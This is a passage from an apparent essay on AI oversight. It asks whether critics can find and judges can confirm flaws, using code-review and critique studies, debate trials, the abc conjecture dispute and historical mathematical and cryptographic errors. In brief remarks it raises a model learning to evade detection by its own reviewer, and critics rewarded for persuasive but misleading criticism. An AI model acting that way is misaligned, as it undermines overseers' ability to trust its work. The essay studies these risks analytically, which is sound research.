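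The medical data also allow a rough comparison between checking and solving. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on a question and could search the internet, and their own answers matched the official ones 51% to 59% of the time. So they were no better at rejecting a persuasive wrong answer than at choosing the right one from five options. The 44% figure also excludes questions where neither of two clinicians had reached the official answer, which should have made checking easier. The wrong answers had already fooled a capable model, so neither figure shows how clinicians would handle ordinary errors.

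Reviewers' expectations can matter too. From the 150th question on, the clinicians knew that the model got only about 20% of such questions right. One clinician's agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%, while the others' stayed at about 54%. The questions before and after the warning were not the same, so the warning may not explain the change.

Errors in an argument are especially hard to identify when its conclusion is right. Some arguments in the programming set were right about whether a program was sound, but for the wrong reasons. When programmers explained what was wrong with such an argument, their explanation matched the reference expert's only 26% of the time, compared with 60% for a broader set of arguments. Part of the gap may come from ambiguity about which error was the main one. A judge would face the same difficulty with a critic who reports a real fault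 for a mistaken reason.

### Reviewing code on a budget

The best evidence that searching for flaws takes less effort than solving problems comes from OpenAI, which trained its coding model to review proposed changes to software. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) measured how much the review depends on the number of tokens (small pieces of text) the model processes. They took flaws that an earlier reviewing model had reported and people had confirmed, and had the newer reviewer look at the same code with different token budgets.

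Using only a small fraction of the tokens it took to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious flaws again. A bigger budget mainly reduced false alarms. The researchers' explanation is that writing a correct change often requires a broad search, while refuting one usually takes a few well-aimed guesses and checks. This is a small-scale example of Leike's view, and it applies better to flaws such as a missing check or a wrong variable than to flaws in the overall design.

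The reviewer found a smaller share of the known flaws in model-written code than in human-written code, and its recall on model-written code fell faster as the budget shrank. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check. The reviewer may also tend to miss the same flaws as the writer, since both are the same underlying model. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

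The study's main stated limitation is that its test contains only flaws people already knew about. If the reviewer reported a new flaw, the test couldn't show whether it was real. The known flaws had also come to light because a similar model reported them. Suppose some code has 100 serious flaws, the earlier model found 40, and the new one finds 36 of those. Its recall on the test is 90%, but it may have found only 36% of all the flaws. The study usefully shows that models can cheaply find flaws that a model can find, but it doesn't measure how many others they miss.

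Recall also depends on how many false alarms developers will put up with. The reviewer finds more real bugs but raises more false alarms when told to report everything than when told to report only serious problems it is sure of. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues want the expected benefit of each comment to exceed the work of checking it plus the expected harm if it is wrong. Suppose a comment has a 60% chance of being right, would save two hours if right, takes 15 minutes to check and wastes another 30 minutes if wrong. It saves 72 − 15 − 12 = 45 minutes on average. If its chance of being right were 20%, it would lose 15 minutes on average.

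The time it takes to check a comment can change the result just as much. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz described a comment on her own old code that she thought was wrong until an hour's work showed it was right. If checking takes an hour, the comment with a 60% chance of being right has no net benefit on average. A reviewer could find such flaws and still do better not to report them.

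In daily use, the reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. Authors alter the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on model-written code, though they acknowledge that no clean measurement exists. Both figures count only the flaws the reviewer reported, and a model that had learned to avoid detection by its own reviewer would leave fewer of those.

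### Errors by stronger models

The proposer's ability matters as much as the checker's. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve thousands of problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then judged solutions from all 15 without seeing the right answers. To make the comparison fair, they looked at problems on which every model had made at least one mistake.

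Checkers usually accepted correct solutions regardless of which model wrote them, but how often they rejected wrong ones depended on the model. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, and only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, which checkers could notice. A strong model might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the rest of the solution looked fine.

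This can make a checker nearly useless once the proposer becomes good. Suppose the checker accepts 95% of correct solutions from both a weak and a strong model. If the weak model gets 300 answers out of 1,000 right, the checker accepts 285 of those and 224 wrong ones, which raises the share of correct answers from 30% to 56%. If the strong model gets 600 right, the checker accepts 570 of those and 332 wrong ones, which raises the share only from 60% to 63%.

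A better problem solver is usually a better checker, though the advantage depends on how hard the problems are. On problems of medium difficulty, checking accuracy rose steadily with the checker's own ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is that checkers often work out their own answer and compare it with the proposed one. When the problem is too hard for them, they get the wrong answer and reject correct solutions.

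The models only had to give a verdict, and an opponent in a debate, with a reason to search and several chances to object, might do better. Still, the fall from 68% to 17% is a problem for plans that rely on a critic as capable as the proposer, because a more capable proposer makes the critic's job harder even when it makes fewer errors.

### Effort, success and capability

Finding flaws had the clearest advantage over solving when researchers measured effort. A few hours of refereeing, or a small share of the tokens the writer had used, turned up real errors in papers and programs that had taken far more work to produce. Flaw finding was also highly reliable for short programs that people could test. On Codeforces problems, where success rates can be compared directly, solving was much easier than breaking a wrong solution. On the medical questions, solving and finding flaws were about equally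 hard. In Ought's experiments, judges who saw one step at a time struggled with claims that a reader of the whole text could have settled easily.

These results are compatible, because a search for flaws can take little effort and still usually fail. A low-effort search that catches a third of the errors is more useful to someone choosing among many proposals than to someone who has to trust a single plan.

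The available evidence doesn't suggest that the gap between models' success at solving problems and at finding flaws closes on its own as models improve. In REFUTE, o3-mini's estimated solving rate was about seven times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its best rate of breaking programs was only twice as high. Four models from one period can't establish a trend, and the solving rates are estimates, but the pattern is consistent with the finding that stronger models' errors are harder to spot.

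The gap may partly reflect what developers train models to do. Most training in mathematics rewards proofs of true statements. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to refute false statements, using theorems with a condition removed. For example, ac is less than bc if a is less than b and c is positive. Without the condition on c, the claim is false, as a = 1, b = 2 and c = −1 is a counterexample. Removing conditions gave them about 575,000 practice problems, though some of the claims may still be true.

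Any counterexample has to violate the removed condition, so training also gave partial credit for candidates that violated it. For example, a model would get partial credit for proposing c = −1 with a = 2 and b = 1, even though a isn't less than b. Training with partial credit reached a first-attempt success rate of 49% on held-out problems, compared with 43% without it.

Li and colleagues then tested their newly trained system on 1,058 problems from textbooks of counterexamples. A model had to find a counterexample and prove in Lean that it worked. Four general-purpose models solved between 19 and 61 problems at the first attempt, and the best earlier theorem-proving model solved 127. The new system, made of two fairly small models, solved 222, and 302 when it had nine attempts. Li and colleagues report counts instead of percentages because some of the problems contain mistakes. The test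 also doesn't separate the difficulty of finding the counterexample from the difficulty of writing the Lean proof.

Wei's verifier's law would predict this improvement, since a computer can check each counterexample in seconds. There is no such quick check for the film reviews, because somebody has to notice that an argument lacks a piece of evidence before anyone can reward a model for noticing it.

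## Is a flaw easy to confirm once someone has pointed to it?

A critic is useful only if a judge who would never have found the flaw herself can recognise it once it is pointed out. Christiano asked for an example of a software vulnerability that a judge could not recognise even then. Wentworth gave none and replied that people would rarely notice such cases.

This argument is good for flaws that nobody can confirm, but weaker for flaws that are merely slow to confirm, which Christiano suggested looking for instead. If there are vulnerabilities that no judge can confirm, there should be others that take a skilled judge ten or 100 hours, and security teams should run into those regularly. After 100 hours, the team would know that the vulnerability was real and would remember how long it took to confirm. A shortage of slow cases would therefore be some evidence against impossible ones. Neither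 man had a count of slow cases, so the exchange doesn't settle how common they are.

One can also test this with deliberately planted flaws, because whoever plants a flaw knows that it is real. Wentworth suggested looking at obfuscated C contests, where programmers compete to write working programs that are as hard to read as possible. But an evaluator could refuse anything so unreadable. Christiano's example, the Underhanded C Contest, is a better test because its entries look innocent. But contest judges can only reward tricks they understand, which tends to exclude the cases Wentworth has in mind.

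His other evidence was juries. He argued that jury trials are notoriously unreliable, so there must be cases where one lawyer points out the flaw in the other's argument and a typical juror can't tell that the lawyer is right. He thought clever people shouldn't assume they are free of the same problem. A commenter answered that juries could be unreliable for other reasons, and that their bad reputation may concern the facts of the case instead of the arguments. For example, a jury may convict an innocent man because the defence never found the witness who saw him in another town. Nobody showed that jury a flaw, so its mistake isn't evidence of whether jurors recognise one. Neither side cited a study of jurors who had heard a correct objection. Jury errors do suggest that a contest between two advocates can end in the wrong verdict, which is a problem for debate as a whole but not necessarily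 for the confirming step.

### Reports a judge can test and reports she has to weigh

Some reports of a flaw include a counterexample that a judge can test. She can type the critic's symbols into the login page, simulate the morning when roads 7 and 19 are closed, or put Alpöge's two inputs into his map. She doesn't have to follow the critic's reasoning or trust him, and if the report is false, the test will usually show that.

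Running a counterexample can still take a lot of work. Another commenter knew exactly what was wrong with some software but could not write a test that reproduced it. Suppose a program fails only when two requests arrive at almost the same moment, which happens once in 10,000 runs. The judge needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. If she sees no failure in 1,000 runs, she has learned very little.

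Other reported flaws can't be confirmed by running a test. A critic may say that a step in an argument doesn't follow, that a summary leaves out the main point, or that a study has chosen the wrong control group. The judge then has to decide whether the critic is right, which can be as hard as the original question. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give the example of asking how to solve climate change. Assessing the answer may raise complex economic questions, and assessing the answers to those may require predictions about the effects of climate change.

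Mathematicians have disagreed for eight years about one reported flaw, even though they largely agree on what a proof is. That agreement ought to make reported flaws easier to confirm in mathematics than in any other field.

### The dispute over the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It compares c with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 4 + 11 = 15, the product is 2 × 11 × 3 × 5 = 330, much larger than 15. For 1 + 8 = 9, it is 2 × 3 = 6, smaller than 9. According to the conjecture, c rarely exceeds the product by much. More exactly, for any exponent greater than 1, such as 1.01, c is larger than the product raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases.

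Shinichi Mochizuki claimed a proof in 2012. It was about 1,000 pages long and relied on inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which he had spent 20 years developing alone. The Spektrum article *Streit unter Mathematikern* reports that six years passed before experts began to understand the details. In 2018 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, and Jakob Stix announced that they had found a serious gap that could not be closed. They said it was in the proof of Corollary 3.12, in the third of Mochizuki's four papers.

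Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, explains the purpose of that step. The proof tries to limit the height, a measure of size, of an elliptic curve (a curve given by a certain kind of cubic equation). It joins two copies of the same number system so that each number in one corresponds to its Nth power in the other. This correspondence preserves multiplication, since (2 × 3)² = 2² × 3², but not addition, since (2 + 3)² is 25 and 2² + 3² is 13. Taking Nth powers multiplies the height by N. If the two copies still give nearly the same height, then the height and N times the height differ only by a small error, which limits the height. For example, if N = 100 and the error is at most 990, the height is at most 10. The proof compares the two copies on a single scale in Corollary 3.12.

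Scholze and Stix travelled to Japan to discuss the step with Mochizuki, but they didn't reach agreement. Mochizuki maintains that they treat different objects as the same and so draw false conclusions. In 2021 a journal whose chief editor was Mochizuki published a revised version of the proof.

Most specialists side with Scholze and Stix. According to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, they regard the abc conjecture as open, and few will still comment on the dispute. The blog post *ABC is Still a Conjecture* describes the remaining defenders as a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham, and the online reference nLab lists the proof of Corollary 3.12 as incorrect. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, disagrees with both sides. The proof has to compare many versions of a certain structure, and Joshi argues that Mochizuki never properly showed that there is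 more than one. In his view, Scholze and Stix recognised this problem but wrongly concluded that several versions cannot exist. So even people who agree on where the problem is may disagree on whether anyone can fix it.

An independent group in Japan has been trying to settle the question since 2023. Its Project LANA aims to write IUT in Lean so that a machine can check it. In July 2026 it published an interim report, which ZEN Mathematics Center's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) summarises. Many of the project's members still can't see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11, the result before it. They find no clear explanation of why two calculations of the same quantity must agree. They don't rule out a real gap, but are withholding judgement because they may not yet understand the theory deeply enough.

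Mochizuki has his own five-stage plan for a Lean version. By April 2026 his group had written what he calls skeletal code for the last part of the disputed step, but it wasn't yet detailed enough to release. He considers the logic of this step simple. He thinks mathematicians won't study the papers seriously until they have some confidence in the theory, which they can't gain without studying the papers.

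A complete Lean proof of the abc conjecture would decide the matter in Mochizuki's favour. Finishing only the first stage would show that Corollary 3.12 follows from a formal version of Theorem 3.11, and critics could still ask whether the papers prove that version. A failed attempt wouldn't vindicate Scholze and Stix, since the cause could be a gap in the proof or in the formalisers' understanding. Formalisation can be fast when the argument is well understood. Anthropic reports that its model Claude produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, but specialists had accepted Andrew Wiles's proof of that theorem for about three decades.

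The dispute suggests that a flaw can be hard to confirm even after someone has named it. Scholze and Stix said exactly where to look, and a group of mathematicians still can't say whether the flaw is real after more than two years of checking. An outsider can do little more than count the experts on each side. Searching for a numerical counterexample doesn't help either, because the conjecture may well be true even if the proof is wrong.

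The dispute over Mochizuki's proof is also unusual. When a referee found a gap in the first version of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, Wiles accepted it and repaired it a year later with a former student. Most mathematicians have responded to Mochizuki's proof much as Christiano would recommend, by refusing to rely on it until somebody explains it better. If the proof turns out to be right, they will have gone without a major theorem for many years.

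### People who hear a model's criticism

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether criticism from a language model helps people judge short summaries. Participants received a passage, a request such as "Summarize the story's setting" and an answer, and listed every flaw they could find. In half the conditions, they also saw eight criticisms written by the model. One criticism, for example, was that an answer gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom when the kingdom was in a video game. A reader can confirm this by looking at the passage.

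Participants listed about 50% more faults when they had a model's suggestions. They may simply have accepted bad criticisms, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that the writer recorded. Participants found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with help. The writers of the misleading summaries considered 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the aided ones, so the suggestions didn't make participants noticeably more gullible.

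More than half the planted flaws still went unreported. The 45% figure doesn't distinguish flaws the model failed to mention from flaws it mentioned but the participant ignored. The task was also fairly easy, taking people about ten minutes at most, so it is weak evidence about how people judge problems that are too hard for them.

A model may also recognise a bad answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. In one, the model estimated which answer was less likely to contain a flaw. In the other, it criticised both answers and a person judged how serious each criticism was. If choosing by the estimates gives better answers than choosing by the criticisms, the model probably has some knowledge that its criticisms leave out.

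The estimates did better for summaries and for logic puzzles that ask for values making a formula true. The criticisms did better for adding six-digit numbers and answering questions about a text. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models grew, even though larger models wrote more helpful criticisms. Part of the gap may not come from hidden knowledge of flaws, because a model could recognise a careless writer's style and mark the answer down without noticing a specific mistake. Still, a critic can't help a judge with knowledge it doesn't express, much as a debater loses when he knows an argument is wrong but can't say where.

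OpenAI later trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. Other contractors then reviewed the code, spending a median of about 50 minutes on each piece. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human reviewer's in 63% of comparisons.

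But CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. The researchers could reduce this by making it write shorter criticisms, but it then missed more real bugs. Teams of one person and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, mainly because people often deleted comments they didn't believe.

Even experienced programmers didn't always find the reports easy to confirm. Contractors agreed more often about the quality of a criticism when they also had a description of the known bug. Critics trained without such descriptions were much worse, which McAleese and colleagues suspect was due to inconsistent ratings. This suggests that people judge criticism best when they already know the answer, but they don't know it when they rely on a critic in practice. The study also used short code and didn't test bugs spread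 over many lines, which may be the hardest to explain.

### Judges who hear competing arguments

A judge may do better if a second speaker can challenge the critic. In several early trials of debate, two debaters who had read a short science-fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it, and the judge hadn't read the story. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports promising results from two such trials, one with human participants in 2023 and one with models in 2024. A larger 2024 trial on a broader range of reasoning tasks showed limited benefits. A likely reason is that the judge of a story lacks only the text, and a debater can show her the decisive passage. On a hard reasoning problem, she may have every fact and still be unable to follow the argument.

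Wen and colleagues tested a related idea, that judging a criticism is easier than writing one and that judging the judgement is easier still. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice tests of 64 questions each. Some participants answered directly. Others compared two of these answers, along with the reasoning behind them, and then gave their own. A third group also saw two of those comparisons. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% and then to 91%, and a fourth group that received everything reached 94%.

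The later groups benefited from other people's work, so Wen and colleagues compared them with simple votes that took about the same total effort. A majority vote among five direct answers got 82% of the mathematics questions right, which means extra effort alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the rise from 66% to 91%. In an English reading test, the group that judged criticisms did no better than a majority vote among the criticisms; both got about 61%. On mathematics, judging criticisms of an answer took slightly longer on average than solving the problem from scratch (15.5 minutes against 14.6), but on Chinese reading questions judging took 10 minutes and solving took 18.

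The same people also judged models that were better at the task than they were. On harder mathematics questions, they scored 44% alone, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 63%. They scored 69% after reading two of the model's answers, 70% when they also had the model's criticisms of those answers, and 66% after a further round of criticism. On an advanced English test, they scored 34% alone and between 64% and 72% as judges, and the model scored 66%. One question is worth 1.6 percentage points, so some of these differences amount to one or two questions. The judges did much better than they did alone, but at best slightly better than the model.

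Wen and colleagues had also removed every question that the model always or never answered correctly. On the remaining questions, the model's answers often disagreed, which could alert a judge that something was wrong. A judge gets no such hint from a model that always makes the same mistake. Models acting as judges depended heavily on the answers they received. Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly 55.5% of the time when given one right and one wrong answer, but only 1.1% of the time when given two wrong answers.

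People sometimes misjudge even a single statement in a criticism. In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) split criticisms into their smallest claims, such as "the answer is correct", and asked whether each was true. The original questions mostly required common sense or reading. One asked who is "an injured athlete in bed" if Kevin is far more physically versatile than Nick. A model answered Kevin, and a critic approved the answer. A postgraduate student who judged a sample of 100 claims agreed with the reference labels on 90% of the claims from human critics and 86% of those from models.

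### When most reports are false

Even a good critic can produce mostly false reports if flaws are rare. Suppose 2% of the candidates are flawed, and a critic has a recall of 80% and raises a false alarm on 10% of the sound candidates. Out of 10,000 candidates:

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic reports a flaw | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Critic reports nothing | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
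| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 reports are real, about one in seven. If the judge needs an hour to check each report, she spends about seven hours for every real flaw she confirms.

The proportion of reports that are correct depends on the proposer as well as the critic. If 20% of the candidates were flawed, the same critic would report 1,600 real flaws and 800 false ones, so two-thirds of its reports would be correct. As the proposer improves, that share falls even if the critic stays the same. For half the reports to be correct when 2% of the candidates are flawed, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6%. This is one reason OpenAI accepted lower recall in its later code reviewer.

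McAleese and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they applied CriticGPT to ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who could read its report found a serious one in 24% of cases. In a separate check without the critic, a second contractor rated such answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time. The reports were therefore informative, but about three in four didn't lead to a substantially lower rating. The share of answers that really had a serious flaw might be below 24% if mistaken criticism convinced some reviewers. Saunders and colleagues warn that misleading criticism of a good answer may look just like good criticism of a poor one, and training a critic to win arguments would reward it for producing such criticism.

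The harm from the 980 false alarms depends on what the reports contain. If the judge has to weigh arguments and gets 90% of them right, close to the student's results on simple claims, she accepts 144 of the real reports and 98 of the false ones. About 40% of the reports she accepts are false, and she rejects 16 real ones. If each real report instead comes with an input that makes the program fail, a computer can run all 1,140 tests and reject every false alarm. The judge then misses only the 40 flaws that the critic never mentioned.

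## What makes the search for a flaw cheap or open-ended

Flaws vary in how hard they are to find, so a critic that finds 80% of all flaws can still have little chance of finding a particular one. Some show up the first time anyone runs a program, while others survive years of expert scrutiny. How much work the search takes depends on the critic's skill, the flaw, and what people already know about the kind of thing they are checking.

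### Trying one number after another

Three false claims about whole numbers can each be refuted by a single number, and anyone can look for one by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime fails at n = 40, where the formula gives 1,681, which is 41². The formula goes back to Leonhard Euler. It gives 43, 47 and 53 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and it keeps giving primes up to n = 39, which gives 1,601. A patient person can find the counterexample by hand, but rewriting the formula as n × (n + 1) + 41 makes it obvious, because when n is 40 this is 40 × 41 plus one more 41.

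Pólya's conjecture is that, up to any limit from 2 onwards, at least half the numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Up to 10 there is a tie, with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 on the odd side and 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10 on the even side. George Pólya showed in 1919 that the conjecture would imply the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about primes. Minoru Tanaka established in 1980 that it first fails at 906,150,257. The failures around that point all lie within a stretch of about 338,000 numbers, and the even side never leads by more than 829 out of 906 million. Someone who tested random limits below a billion would land in this stretch about once in 3,000 tries.

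Mertens's conjecture is about a running total over the whole numbers. A number counts as +1 if it is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if it is a product of an odd number of them, and 0 if some prime divides it more than once. The number 1 counts as +1, and the total for the numbers from 1 to 10 is −1. In 1897 Franz Mertens worked out the totals up to 10,000 by hand and conjectured that beyond 1 the total, ignoring its sign, always stays below the square root of the last number counted.

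Von Sterneck made a slightly stronger claim, that beyond 200 the total stays below half the square root. In the 1960s Neubauer found by computer that this fails near 7.76 billion. At 7,766,842,813 the total is 50,286, about 0.57 times the square root. According to *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025), the ratio stays at or below 0.571 up to 10¹⁶. Hurst (2026), in *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function*, calculated every total up to that point in 7.4 days, which had taken him 7.5 months in 2018. At that speed a computer would pass 906 million in less than a tenth of a second.

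Yet Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved Mertens's conjecture in 1985 without finding a number for which it fails, and nobody has found one since. Kim and Nguyen (2025) explain how the disproof works in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*. The total divided by the square root of x behaves like a sum of infinitely many waves, which rise and fall as the logarithm of x grows. The heights of the waves add up to infinity, so the sum will exceed 1 wherever enough of them peak together.

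Such places are rare. If 50 waves each have to be in the right tenth of their cycle, a random point works about once in 10⁵⁰ tries. But finding a good point is also a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In 1982 Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published a fast method for such problems, and Odlyzko and te Riele used it to line up the waves. Kim and Nguyen report that every known disproof uses this kind of method.

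Using newer lattice methods, they showed that the smallest counterexample is below e^(1.96 × 10¹⁹), a number with about 8.5 billion billion digits. Their best result took barely half a day on a single processor core. Earlier researchers had extrapolated from known totals and expected the first counterexample near e^(5.15 × 10²³), an exponent at least 26,000 times too large.

| False claim | First failure | Finding it by trying every number |
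|---|---|---|
| n² + n + 41 is always prime | 40 | an afternoon by hand |
| Pólya's conjecture | 906,150,257 | under a minute on an ordinary computer |
| Mertens's conjecture | above 10¹⁶ and below e^(1.96 × 10¹⁹) | out of reach |

Just storing a number near the upper limit for the first counterexample to Mertens's conjecture would take about 3.5 million one-terabyte disks. Testing even a far smaller number is slow. Hurst needed 34.6 days to calculate the conjecture's sum at 10²⁵. *A round of Pintz* refers to the "current futility" of trying to find the first counterexample precisely.

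The speed of each test matters as much as the number of places to look. The delivery company's 13-day search assumed that each simulation takes a millionth of a second. If a dispatcher needed a minute to check each combination, the same search would take two million years. Such estimates can also mislead, as in the Mertens case, where the people who found the flaw did not search through the numbers.

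### When each step is right on its own

A flaw takes less work to find when it is all in one place. The flaw in Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was instead in how two steps interacted.

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border always differ. This is the four colour theorem, and Kempe, a London barrister and mathematician, published a proof of it in 1879. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours, so he supposed that everything else was already coloured and looked for a colour for that country. The hard case has five neighbours that already use all four colours. Suppose they are red, blue, green, yellow and blue, in order around the blank country.

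Kempe started at the first blue neighbour, took every country reachable from it through only blue and yellow countries, and swapped the two colours throughout this group, which keeps the colouring valid. He showed that in the troublesome situation one such swap turns the first blue neighbour yellow, and another, using blue and green, turns the second blue neighbour green. No neighbour is blue any more, so the blank country can be blue.

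Either swap works alone. But a yellow country in the first group may share a border with a green country in the second, and if Kempe makes both swaps, both countries turn blue. Percy Heawood noticed this in 1890 and drew a map of 25 countries on which it happens. He also used part of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours always suffice.

If one worker in a tree of small tasks had checked the first swap and another had checked the second, both would have approved. Finding the flaw required asking whether the swaps could interfere with each other. An argument with 100 steps has 4,950 pairs of steps and 161,700 groups of three, so checking every combination takes far more work than checking every step. The steps in most combinations are unrelated, and a good reader knows which combinations to check.

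Testing the conclusion could not have exposed Kempe's error either. The theorem is true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with the help of a computer in 1976, so no map needs five colours. The error is in Kempe's recipe. A modern evaluator could write the recipe as a program, run it on many small maps and see it fail quite soon, since it fails on some colourings of a map with nine countries. The flaw took 11 years to find partly because nobody could search for it this way in the 1880s.

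### Kinds of flaw that people already know

Programmers know that a program must not trust a stranger's claim about how long a message is. In 2012, a new feature of OpenSSL, which protected a large share of web traffic, broke this rule. A visitor could send a short word, claim that it was 64,000 characters long, and receive the word back along with whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords. The bug, later called Heartbleed, stayed in the software until 2014, when two teams found it independently.

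Heartbleed survived because too few people were looking. Once someone looked, it was easy to find because it was a familiar kind of flaw. The searcher goes through the places where the program reads a length and sees whether the program checks it. This procedure is the same for every program, so people can also build tools to do it.

The flaw in SIKE survived even though many people were looking for one. SIKE was a method for two people to agree on a secret key over a public line, and its designers meant it to resist quantum computers. In its core idea, from 2011, both people start from the same public elliptic curve. Each takes a secret walk, in which every step leads to one of a few neighbouring curves, and publishes the curve where the walk ended. In the smallest version of SIKE, one of the two walks had 137 steps with about three choices each, or roughly 10⁶⁵ possibilities.

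For the two walks to lead to a shared secret, each person must also publish where their walk sends two particular points of the starting curve. Cryptographers knew that this extra information might be dangerous. In 2017 Christophe Petit showed that it weakened some variants of the scheme, though not the version proposed for use. In early July 2022, after five years of public review, the American standards agency NIST advanced SIKE to a further round of its competition for new encryption methods.

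At the end of that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. They used a 1997 theorem by Ernst Kani from a different branch of the theory of curves. One can glue two elliptic curves into a surface, and Kani's theorem shows when such a surface, after a walk of its own, splits into two curves again. Castryck and Decru used the extra points to turn the theorem into a test. They guessed a small piece of the secret walk and built the corresponding surface. If the surface split, the guess was right, and they moved on to the next piece.

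The test shrank the search from 10⁶⁵ possible walks to a few hundred tests because it let an attacker check each step separately. Similarly, if each dial on a four-dial bicycle lock clicked at the right digit, a thief would need at most 40 tries instead of 10,000.

David Jao, one of SIKE's designers, said the mathematics behind the attack was decades old and that someone could have noticed it at any time. The attack was hard to find because it wasn't on any list of known attacks, and the people who studied SIKE mostly didn't work with two-dimensional surfaces. The flaw was easy to confirm, since anyone could run the published program and see it recover a key. This supports Wei Dai's point that evaluating a cipher depends on knowing what can go wrong. It also gives less reason to expect that a critic as good as the designers will find what they missed, unless the critic knows something they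 don't.

### Flaws that nobody expects

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a square grid with spacing 1 form nearly two such pairs per point. If the spacing is 1/5 instead, a point in the middle has 12 others at distance 1, because one can go five steps along a row or column, or three steps one way and four the other. That makes nearly six pairs per point. Erdős showed that with grids like these the number of pairs per point can grow without limit, but very slowly. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For example, there should be fewer than n¹·⁰¹ pairs once n is large enough, and the same should hold for any other exponent above 1.

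On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found a counterexample to the conjecture. For some exponent above 1, there are arbitrarily large arrangements of points that exceed it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture and that the model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. Unlike the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, this one did not come with a calculation anyone could repeat in minutes. Nine mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper, which also gave a streamlined version.

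According to *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, the conjecture survived for 80 years largely because Erdős's grids were so elegant that most mathematicians assumed they were about the best possible and tried to prove it. An expert in algebraic number theory who had looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but experts in that field had no particular reason to work on this problem. That judgement was made with the answer already known, like van den Essen's reconstruction of Alpöge's map, but it fits what happened next. Once mathematicians knew that this kind of counterexample existed, they knew where to look for more. Within weeks, others had improved the result substantially, and a group of four had used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing conjecture of Erdős.

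Expectations may affect models too. Quanta Magazine reports that two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, gave Erdős problems to GPT-5.2 and found that it made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make the problems sound easier. This is their impression, not a controlled comparison. If it is right, a model asked to review a respected design may search less thoroughly than one told that there is a flaw, as the models in the REFUTE benchmark were.

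### What language models changed in 2026

In a blog post of 12 August 2026, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked why the most famous results by language models were nearly all examples or counterexamples. He does not think that models have a special talent for existence claims. Even when proving a theorem, mathematicians constantly look for things that exist, such as an intermediate property that links an assumption to a conclusion.

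Gowers bases his explanation on two clear strengths of models, their broad knowledge of mathematics and the speed that lets them make many failed attempts before one succeeds. These strengths suit some ways of looking for an example better than others. He expects models to be good at trying a field's standard examples in turn. For a conjecture about functions that turn a list of yeses and noes into a single yes or no, the standard examples might include a majority vote, the function that copies one entry, and the function that outputs yes when the number of yeses is odd. He also expects models to do well when one can choose an example at random and show that it probably works, or build it piece by piece so that each piece meets one requirement.

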